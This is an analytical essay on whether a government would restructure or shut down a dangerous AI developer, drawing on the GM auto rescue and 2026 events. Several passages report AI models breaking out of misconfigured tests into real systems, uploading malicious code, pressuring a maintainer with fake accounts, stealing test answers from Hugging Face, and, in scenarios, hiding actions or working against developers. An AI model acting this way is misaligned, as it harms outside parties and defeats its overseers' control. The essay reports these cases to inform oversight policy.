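The public accounts also leave out moral hazard. The Congressional Oversight Panel warned that after the auto rescue, any large enough company, not only a bank, might seem "too big to fail." It also thought the government had put better-managed carmakers at a disadvantage. Ford, for example, still had to repay its debts, while GM escaped most of its own.

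GM's behavior before the rescue may have been moral hazard. In late 2008 its managers refused to make contingency plans for bankruptcy, which Rattner thought added materially to the cost of saving the company. Zywicki suspects they refused in order to make a collapse messier and give the government more reason to help. He offers a similar explanation for the UAW's refusal to make concessions during the Senate negotiations that December. Another plausible reason for GM's refusal is that news of bankruptcy preparations might have frightened customers away. Whatever its managers intended, their lack of preparation made it harder for the government to let GM fail. Regulators could reduce this danger by requiring important companies to prepare for an orderly closure before they get into trouble.

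The harsh terms probably limited moral hazard among owners and executives, since few people in their position would want the same rescue. Workers, suppliers and customers did much better than they would have in a liquidation, and they had more reason to expect help next time.

### Did lenders charge unionized companies more?

After the Chrysler sale, Warren Buffett and other investors warned that lenders would become more cautious if the government could favor a union over creditors with collateral. Two groups of economists tested this prediction using corporate bonds. If investors had become more worried about unions, the bonds of heavily unionized companies should have lost value, and those companies would have paid more to borrow.

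Anginer and Warburton (2014), in *The Chrysler effect*, found no evidence that bondholders of highly unionized firms reacted badly to the rescue. In an earlier World Bank summary, also titled *The Chrysler Effect*, Anginer reported that these bonds rose in value. He thought investors now expected the government to support unionized companies, which would be a sign of moral hazard.

Blaylock, Edwards and Stanfield (2015), in *The Role of Government in the Labor–Creditor Relationship*, reached a different conclusion. They found that around the government's intervention, bonds in more unionized industries had lower abnormal returns (the part of a gain or loss that normal market movements don't explain), and investors demanded higher yields on them. The effect was stronger for companies closer to financial distress, and it also appeared where workers had more bargaining power or pension obligations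 were larger.

Both groups may have found a real effect, because a rescue can reduce what a lender recovers after a default and also make default less likely. Suppose a lender holds a $100 bond and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company will default. If it expects to get back $60 after a default, its expected loss is 10 percent of $40, or $4. Now suppose the lender fears that a union will be paid first, leaving the lender only $40. Its expected loss rises to $6, and the bond becomes less valuable. But if the lender also believes that a government rescue would cut the chance of default to 6 percent, its expected loss falls to $3.60, and the bond becomes more valuable than it was originally.

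The evidence does not support the prediction that lending to unionized companies in general would suffer badly. Blaylock and colleagues' results are more worrying for weak companies with powerful unions or large pension obligations, whose lenders would have the most to lose if a government again chose which creditors to protect.

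## How the US government has treated AI companies since 2025

The auto rescue gave large companies more reason to hope for public help, and in November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, seemed to ask for it. She told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop", meaning a guarantee, could help the company borrow for data centers and chips. She soon withdrew the remark and said the word had muddied her point.

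OpenAI got no backstop. Over the following year, the government intervened forcefully at two AI companies, Anthropic and Nvidia. Neither company was short of money, and neither intervention was a response to an unsafe AI model.

### Refusing a bailout in advance

David Sacks, President Donald Trump's adviser on AI, responded to Friar by ruling out any federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers and that if one failed, "others will take its place." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed government loan guarantees for American chip factories.

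Obama's economists had made a similar argument against saving Chrysler. That argument is strong if only one company fails, but if investors lost faith in AI generally, several developers might run out of money together, as GM and Chrysler did.

The White House could also refuse without consequence, because OpenAI could still raise private money. Henry Paulson's refusal to spend TARP money on carmakers lasted only a month. Sacks's statement is good evidence of what the administration wanted lenders to believe, but weaker evidence of what it would do in a crisis.

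In January 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, who chaired the Congressional Oversight Panel during the auto rescue, wrote to OpenAI about the possibility of a taxpayer bailout. Campaigners also opposed any bailout. Objecting early makes sense because a company that expects no rescue has more reason than GM had to prepare for bankruptcy.

### Public stakes and a plan to nationalize

In 2026, discussion of public stakes in AI companies mostly began from the worry that a few owners would become enormously rich. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed in June to sell shares to the public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. Some people proposed that the government take shares for a national investment fund, or use the companies' revenue to pay taxpayers a dividend.

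The administration was already comfortable owning parts of companies. *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a Council on Foreign Relations count of 49 government investments since January 2025, worth $30.8 billion, including a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. The government also gained veto rights over some decisions at U.S. Steel when it approved the company's sale to a Japanese competitor, and it took a share of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to China, first 15 percent and later 25 percent. It had bargaining power over U.S. Steel and Nvidia without rescuing them because both needed its permission.

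Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders went much further, proposing that the US nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies failed. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they argue that the two companies may never earn enough to satisfy shareholders. Training a leading model is expensive, and a newer one replaces it within months. Customers are learning to use less AI for the same work, and open and Chinese competitors give away models that are only a few months behind.

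The proposal would split each AI company in two. Government agencies resembling the national laboratories would develop the products under congressional oversight. Locally or regionally owned public utilities would run the computing, under strict rules on what they could charge. Researchers would earn salaries on something like civil-service scales, and anyone unhappy with that could leave. Executives and investors would get no large payouts.

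The plan has some advantages. Congress already manages about $200 billion of research spending, and Switzerland, Spain and Singapore have public AI laboratories. A public developer could also avoid building ever larger models just to impress investors.

Schneier and Sanders's economic argument undermines part of their case. If the best models are nearly interchangeable and free ones are close behind, customers could switch when a developer failed, and the public would have less reason to save it. Keeping skilled teams together would be the stronger reason for a rescue, but large pay cuts might drive those teams away. The essay also leaves out what the government would pay and what lenders would receive, which caused much of the fighting in the car bankruptcies.

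Schneier and Sanders want public control partly because they distrust corporate motives, but a market failure would trigger their plan whether or not the models were dangerous. The plan would not cover a profitable company with a dangerous model.

### Why the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it told Anthropic to allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude.

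Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes emails in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, explained why. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

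On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. The second threat implied that the department needed Claude, which the first treated as too dangerous to use.

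Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on them. He also threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on March 3. It was the first applied to an American company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

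Anthropic could lose far more than one contract. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that if the full restrictions stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and its total 2026 revenue would be several billion dollars lower.

In this dispute, Anthropic itself argued that its model, Claude, was not safe enough for a particular job. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

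### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the February orders and the first designation, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, left the other designation in force while it heard the case. It then upheld that designation by two votes to one (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026).

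| | District court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A defense procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes, the law is about sabotage by an adversary | No, a supplier's motives do not matter |
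| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Could notice come after the decision? | No | Yes, because the matter was urgent |

The judges also disagreed about how much power Anthropic had over Claude. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not read, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The company could change Claude's behavior only by training a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. The D.C. Circuit replied that the Pentagon would need new versions, each shaped by Anthropic through training, because it could not rely on systems "trapped in amber".

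Both points are fair, but the D.C. Circuit's point applies to every company that trains an AI model. If being able to train the next version is enough to make a supplier a security risk, the government could treat many AI companies as risks. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and being called a threat.

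On free speech, Lin's account of the February orders is more convincing. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon would want another supplier, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to find one. But the refusal does not explain why a company that sells boots to the Pentagon should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" in his announcement, and the Pentagon complained in its memo about the company's dealings with the press. The D.C. Circuit's conclusion is easier to defend because that court was reviewing a narrower measure.

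On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they suggest that the September ruling may not be final.

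### The government kept using Claude

Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days of Trump's order. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury removed it by the end of the following week. The national-security agencies moved more slowly, although the designation was supposed to protect their systems.

On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a powerful model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. *Scoop* (2026), an Axios report, cites two people who said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was soon using it. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, while government lawyers were defending the claim that Anthropic was a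 threat.

Lin rightly thought this behavior was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. An agency might accept some risk to get a uniquely useful tool, but it would be strange for it to seek wider cooperation with a company it believed might sabotage its software.

Replacing Claude also took longer than planned. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline ended at the start of September. On September 11, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials were still moving classified work to other models. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by October 5, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that cites the BBC. The report attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, including Maven, the software company Palantir's platform for sorting and analyzing intelligence.

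Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said that replacing Claude had no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar had an interest in reassuring a major customer, but his account is plausible because the Pentagon kept Claude running while it brought in models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The switch still took about seven months with several competitors ready to help, and a sudden loss of service would have been much harder to manage.

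### Trump and Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it would need a license to export its H20 chip to China. That August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in exchange for export licenses.

Trump had spent the previous week calling for Huang's return. Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* cites a Semafor report that Trump phoned a board meeting to argue for it. "I made the deal," he said in an interview quoted in ABC News' *'I made the deal'* (2026).

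Osmonbekov cites a Wall Street Journal report that Trump also assured Nvidia's directors his administration would not punish the company for possible violations of export controls or securities law if it rehired Huang. The Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating Nvidia at the time. Unlike GM when the Treasury removed Rick Wagoner, Nvidia did not need public money, but the government could still offer it leniency.

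The security question remained open. Nvidia said that senior officials had given it "input" and that it was now confident Huang posed no national-security risk, but it did not name the officials or describe their evidence. Trump said a thorough government investigation had exonerated Huang. ABC News asked the White House which investigation he meant, while Mollman reported that federal authorities were still looking into the alleged spying. The New York Times reported that Trump was briefed in 2025 on intelligence that the woman was passing information to Beijing, and chose not to act. The board was relying on assurances from a president who had already publicly sided with Huang, which are much weaker evidence than an independent finding.

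The share price gave both Trump and the directors a reason to want Huang back. The fall in Nvidia's shares had helped wipe out the Nasdaq's gains for the year. *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the shares rose more than 34 percent in one morning after the board reversed itself. Trump told the Journal that the falling price had helped his case. When an interviewer asked whether the slide had influenced him, he answered "Probably so" but said the long term mattered more (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang*). He also had a personal interest, because his investment accounts had bought between $152,004 and $380,000 of Nvidia stock in September.

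The concerns about Huang were serious, but they were about espionage and restricted chips reaching China, not how any AI model behaved. The government used its influence to restore a chief executive whose board had decided to go on without him, before the investigations had finished.

### When AI models entered real systems

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left them connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

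Anthropic investigated the incidents itself. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they did. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported.

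The British government's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its own test in July. The institute had switched off Mythos 5's cybersecurity safeguards and left its internet access on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. When the institute later repeated the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, so confusion about what was simulated cannot fully explain its behavior.

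In October Anthropic reported more unintended actions by its models on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In one case an older model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

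The most concrete restriction therefore came from Anthropic itself, which stopped a risky kind of testing but stayed in business and kept Claude available to customers. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the incidents, since outsiders might never have traced them all, but it also decided how thoroughly to investigate itself. No American authority appears to have fined a developer over these intrusions or ordered one to stop work.

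The government responded much more harshly to its contract dispute with Anthropic in February, which led to a government-wide ban within days, than to break-ins by AI models, which mostly led to company reports and changes in testing. The milder response was reasonable because the break-ins caused limited known damage. But it is also easier for a government to stop buying a product than to decide whether a developer's safety precautions are good enough, and American officials had few rules to apply in 2026.

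### What state laws allow

States have written most of the American rules for advanced AI models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on January 1, 2027. Both require large developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report the worst incidents. Illinois has gone slightly further by requiring outside audits.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
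|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | – |
| Other notable power or duty | Protection for whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Independent audits every year from 2028 |

New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company at that threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue. The fine might still hurt the company's reputation, and its published safety plans could help people who sue it.

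The reporting rules may also miss incidents like those of 2026. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody might not count, even if it revealed a dangerous tendency. A state would depend on the company to recognize a danger and report it, as NHTSA depended on GM in the ignition switch case.

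None of the three laws creates a license that officials could revoke, or lets them replace a developer's managers or close the company. The laws could help a state learn of a danger sooner, but they leave it with few ways to respond.

### Proposals to stop dangerous training

Amodei wants the federal government to have stronger powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government-backed evaluators working inside the leading laboratories. The government could block a training run it judged too risky. A developer that produced a much stronger model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

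A model gains its abilities during training, so blocking training could prevent a danger that a recall would address only after the model was finished. The company could keep selling its existing models in the meantime. Amodei opposes a general pause, and his proposal is much closer to a safety regulator's power over one product than to a shutdown.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Anthropic has an obvious interest in rules that it could afford to follow and others could not. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, but their support does not answer Sacks's objection because they also run leading laboratories. A better answer is that the rules would not apply to a small competitor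 until it had nearly caught up with the frontier laboratories. The proposal would still depend on officials who could judge a training run before anyone had seen the finished model, and the dispute over Claude suggests that they would also need protection from political pressure.

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

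The suit is harder to dismiss as science fiction because the defendants' own executives issued those warnings. But California courts generally require private plaintiffs under this law to have lost money or property, which is a problem for these plaintiffs because the main harm they fear has not happened. A judge might also hesitate to settle a question of national policy under a law better known for cases about misleading advertising. Even a complete victory would stop only the development of new models, and the companies could presumably keep selling the old ones.

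By early December 2026, no authority had closed a frontier AI developer or forced one to restructure because its models were dangerous. The closest case was in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI had sought the change, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before allowing it. OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept control, and a safety committee kept the power to halt the release of a model. The attorneys general had this influence because they supervise charities and a charity controlled OpenAI, so they had no similar influence over Google or Meta.

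## Would a dangerous AI company be restructured or shut down?

If a leading AI developer's models proved dangerous, the auto rescue suggests that a government would try to restructure the company before it considered closing it. This prediction depends on five premises:

1. Closing the company would cost more than voters and officials would accept.
2. The government has enough power to force changes on the company.
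3. The company can keep operating during the repairs.
4. Someone knows what a repaired company would look like.
5. There is enough time to finish.

All five premises were at least roughly true of GM. The premises about cost and power help predict what a government would do. The others are mostly about whether restructuring would work, and a government might try it even if they were false.

### What closing the company would cost

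Closing a large AI developer overnight would cut off every business and public agency that had built its models into daily work. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, even though it could keep using the model in the meantime. After a sudden closure, voters would know which official to blame for whatever stopped working.

Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* gives several reasons to doubt that the US government would rescue an AI company. Governments save large firms for their jobs or strategic value, not their stock-market value. The carmakers employed many people in politically important Michigan, and Lockheed, rescued in 1971, was critical to military production. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in California, which rarely decides elections. If it failed, other companies could use its data centers, whereas a car plant is expensive to convert. AI developers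 are also unpopular, so saving one could hurt the politicians responsible.

Customers might also find a replacement quickly, as Chrysler's could have, if the best AI models are as interchangeable as Schneier and Sanders believe.

But competitors would need enough computing power to serve the new customers. If the closed company had met 30 percent of demand, the others would have to expand by 43 percent to replace it. They could rent its data centers, but moving their models there would take time. Some of their models might also have the same fault. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, warns that a trick for getting past one developer's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere.

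Leicht is also discussing a company that has run out of money. Its failure would suggest that its products were worth less than investors had thought, which would weaken the case for saving it. A dangerous company, however, could still be profitable and popular with its customers. Even Leicht finds it hard to see how OpenAI could fail without much of the industry failing too, because so many firms have deals with it.

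The cost therefore depends heavily on how quickly the government closes the company. A sudden shutdown might be intolerable, while one spread over six months might only be expensive. This premise is weaker than it was for GM, and it supports a gradual shutdown almost as well as a restructuring.

### Power over a company that does not need money

Goolsbee and Krueger quote Sergio Marchionne, who ran Chrysler after its sale to Fiat, explaining the company's rapid improvement: "when you're broke you change your ways a lot faster." A dangerous AI company might have tens of billions of dollars in the bank, so it might not feel the same pressure to change.

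The government would have to find its power somewhere else.

| Source of power | What the government can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | Demand new leaders, lower debts or a sale | A rich company can refuse the money |
| Contracts | Stop buying, and press its contractors to stop too | The company may have many other customers |
| Licenses | Withhold permission to export a product | No general license for advanced AI models exists |
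| Emergency powers | Require work and direct scarce resources | Congress wrote them mainly to secure supplies for national defense |

The government can restrict an AI company's products without lending it money. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

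David Sacks said a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

On June 30, the government lifted the controls. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company on Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

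Anthropic's other models stayed available, as Ranasinghe (2026) reported, so this was a product withdrawal rather than a shutdown. It also didn't change the company's owners or leaders. But officials could have asked for more before lifting the order, such as an outside monitor or a new chief executive.

A larger demand would have been riskier for the government. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet clearly counts as an export, and in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Anthropic could have kept paying its staff for months while it challenged the order in court, whereas GM would have run out of cash. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who may have included researchers it needed to fix the model.

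Emergency powers reach further in some ways. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the president can require companies to accept contracts and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. During the Korean War, the government used the Defense Production Act to ration aluminum and copper. The government might use the same power to direct an AI developer's computers to other work, but whether that is legal depends on exactly what it demands. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers the extreme case in which the government takes direct control of all work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

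The government therefore has plenty of power, but mostly to stop things. It could still use the threat of a halt to bargain for a restructuring, much as the Treasury did at GM when it threatened to stop lending.

### Can the company keep running during the repairs?

Keeping GM open was mainly a financial risk, although some of its cars had a deadly ignition-switch defect. At a dangerous AI company, the models the business depends on may be the hazard.

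The danger can also come from models that nobody outside the company uses yet. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw in their test environment and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Withdrawing OpenAI's products would not have prevented this. Mehta notes that developers often run their most capable models internally, where few rules apply.

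A government could stop the research and leave the rest of the business running. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes several ways to do this. In the simplest, developers would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, so they would have none left to train new models but could still earn money from existing ones. If a company caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals, the company would withdraw that model until it had a good way to control it.

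OpenAI tried a milder version itself. TechSpot reported in August that the company had slowed development while it added safeguards, but did not say when the slowdown had begun or would end. Monitoring the models was expected to take about 20 percent as much computing power as running them. That much computing is expensive, but a profitable company could probably afford it.

This approach works if the danger comes from a few models that the company can isolate. It fails if older models have the same fault, or if a dangerous model has already copied itself somewhere the company cannot reach. It may also be slow if the company's engineers depend on the dangerous model to write their code and protect their network.

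### What would a repaired AI company look like?

The Treasury could judge GM's restructuring by the company's break-even point and by how its labor costs compared with Toyota's and Honda's. These measures did not reveal the defective ignition switch, but they showed whether the business was likely to survive.

Nobody has an equally good measure of whether an AI company is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for a federal safety framework and found that its most important requirements, including outside audits and tests for severe risks, relied on methods that did not yet exist. A carmaker can cheat on an inspection, but an AI model may itself recognize a test and deliberately do badly on it to hide what it can do.

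Mehta proposes counting the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and for those who can examine its inner workings. A thousand hours by fully independent testers with only ordinary public access would count as 200. The count would show which models nobody had examined properly, though Mehta acknowledges that it would not show which ones were safe.

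A government might not need a complete definition of safety, though. It could ask whether the company can detect a break-in by its own models, whether outside testers have full access, and whether a named person can withdraw a model without the chief executive's permission. It could also return to an older model, whose faults are better known because it has a long public record. Older models can still misbehave, as the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police showed.

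These are useful minimum standards, but a company could meet all of them and still have a dangerous model. This is the weakest of the five premises, but that weakness may not stop a government from restructuring the company, because officials can announce new leaders and an oversight board without knowing whether either will make the models safer.

### Would there be enough time?

Public loans supported GM through the 60 days it had to write a better plan and the 40 days it then spent in court. A bank in trouble can also get more time, because a central bank can lend it almost unlimited amounts. Mehta points out that AI has no equivalent. If a system with harmful goals has spread beyond its developer's control, no amount of money is certain to bring it back under control.

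AI also changes faster than banks or carmakers do. Mehta puts the relevant cycles at weeks to a few quarters, which leaves supervisors little time to think. Fortune reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the break-in days before the developer, OpenAI, connected it to its own testing.

A government can gain time by stopping the dangerous activity before it decides what to do with the company. The June order took effect in hours. Stopping the activity would be faster still if each developer had already written a plan for retiring a dangerous model in an emergency. Mehta compares these plans to the "living wills" that large banks write to explain how regulators could close them safely. Writing a plan for a model would also show which hospitals or power companies depended on it before anyone had to switch it off.

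The government could restructure GM first and close parts of it later, but it would probably have to stop some of a dangerous AI company's activities before restructuring it, even if it never intended to close the whole business.

### A disaster could bring a backlash instead

The prediction so far assumes that officials would want to save the company, but after a disaster they might not. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) compares advanced AI with nuclear power, another industry in which one company's accident can ruin the reputation of all the others. Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues that developers should have to buy catastrophe insurance, but the historical comparison is useful whether or not one agrees with that proposal.

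The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania slowed the growth of American nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. These accidents and Chernobyl also strengthened successful antinuclear movements in other countries, such as Germany and Switzerland. Trout thinks an "AI Three Mile Island" could have a similar effect, because it would get enormous publicity and much of the public already distrusts AI. In the worst case, the industry could collapse, and people might lose the benefits of AI for a generation.

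Trout also considers a rescue possible, but only if a disaster were big enough to force an emergency response and officials considered the industry essential to the economy or national security. Help might come as favorable loans or government contracts instead of an open bailout. But Trout argues that backlash and bailout partly exclude each other, so anyone who expects one should consider the other less likely.

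That argument is persuasive about money, but a backlash does not rule out a restructuring. Japan closed reactors across the country, yet it kept Fukushima's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, in business and took control of it in 2012. In the United States, the nuclear industry responded to Three Mile Island by creating a body to inspect its own plants. According to Trout, that body later forced out two top executives at a plant owner by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Such pressure worked because the regulator could revoke licenses.

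The Institute for Progress worries that public anger could lead to badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centers. Such a ban would limit the industry's growth but leave a dangerous model running in existing data centers.

The timing of the harm probably matters most. If officials learn of a serious danger before many people are hurt, they can negotiate quietly and will worry about the cost of closure. If thousands of people have died, even a good plan to save the company could be politically impossible. The government might then close the company and let competitors take over its staff and computers.

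### An imagined restructuring

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes the restructuring of a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose most advanced model, Agent-4, secretly works against its developers. In October 2027 someone leaks an internal warning to the press. The government responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of officials and executives. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but gives up after employees protest.

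The story then has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, OpenBrain makes a few superficial repairs, and its later systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain makes it harder for copies of Agent-4 to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question isolated copies, catch them contradicting one another, and collect enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

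OpenBrain goes back to an older model, Agent-3, and then builds a replacement whose reasoning people can read. This lets the company see what its model is planning, but the replacement speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

This looks a lot like a forced restructuring. OpenBrain keeps operating under new oversight, retires its most dangerous product and accepts a less profitable one. But the president also uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the advanced projects of five competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 to 50 percent. OpenBrain ends up stronger even though it built the dangerous model, and competitors that had not built one lose their independence. The auto rescue did not give GM Ford's factories, so this would create a worse moral hazard.

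The legal obstacles in the scenario are also unusually small. The competitors' leaders accept token payments and do not sue, because they get positions in the merged project. Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon suggest that real companies would resist.

The stated aim of AI 2027 is predictive accuracy, but the scenario has two opposite endings, so it is weak evidence that a government would choose restructuring. It is more useful as a warning about how a government might choose. The evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive at the time of the vote, and the two outcomes differ by only two members' votes.

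*AI 2027* does not recommend its slowdown ending. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the policy the *AI 2027* team does support, in which the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown that spreads development over perhaps a decade.

### GM's steps at an invented company

Wrenfield is an imaginary AI developer with $30 billion in cash. Hospitals, banks and government offices use its older models, Wren 3 and Wren 4. Its newest model, Wren 5, is already on sale when it breaks into a hospital network during a test and deletes the records of what it did.

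**The deadline.** The government suspends Wren 5 on the day it learns of the break-in and gives Wrenfield 60 days to submit a safety plan, the same time GM had to write its final plan. Wren 3 and Wren 4 stay available. Wrenfield does not need a loan, so the government instead threatens to keep Wren 5 off the market and block its successors.

Wrenfield offers to retrain Wren 5 and filter its output, using Wren 5 to write most of the repairs. It predicts 95 percent fewer dangerous actions. The government's experts reject the plan because the prediction is based on tests that Wrenfield designed and ran itself, much as GM's plan was based on its own hopeful sales forecasts. They also refuse to let a model that hid its actions help repair itself.

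**New leaders.** The government demands a new chief executive before it will consider another plan. Replacing the chief executive could help if the old one had ignored warnings, but the ignition-switch case showed that this might not be enough. Wrenfield therefore also gets outside investigators and a safety chief who can withdraw any model.

**The split.** A new company takes over the older models once independent testers have audited them.

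| | New Wrenfield | Old Wrenfield |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Wren 3 and Wren 4 | Wren 5, offline and sealed as evidence |
| Customers | Contracts for the older models | Refunds for Wren 5 |
| Staff and computers | Most of them | A small team to help investigators |
| Legal claims | Harm from the older models | Harm from Wren 5, with $20 billion to pay for it |

According to Trout, the $20 billion is about the most that commercial insurers could cover. It also corrects a fault in GM's split, which left many injured people with claims against a shell company with almost no assets.

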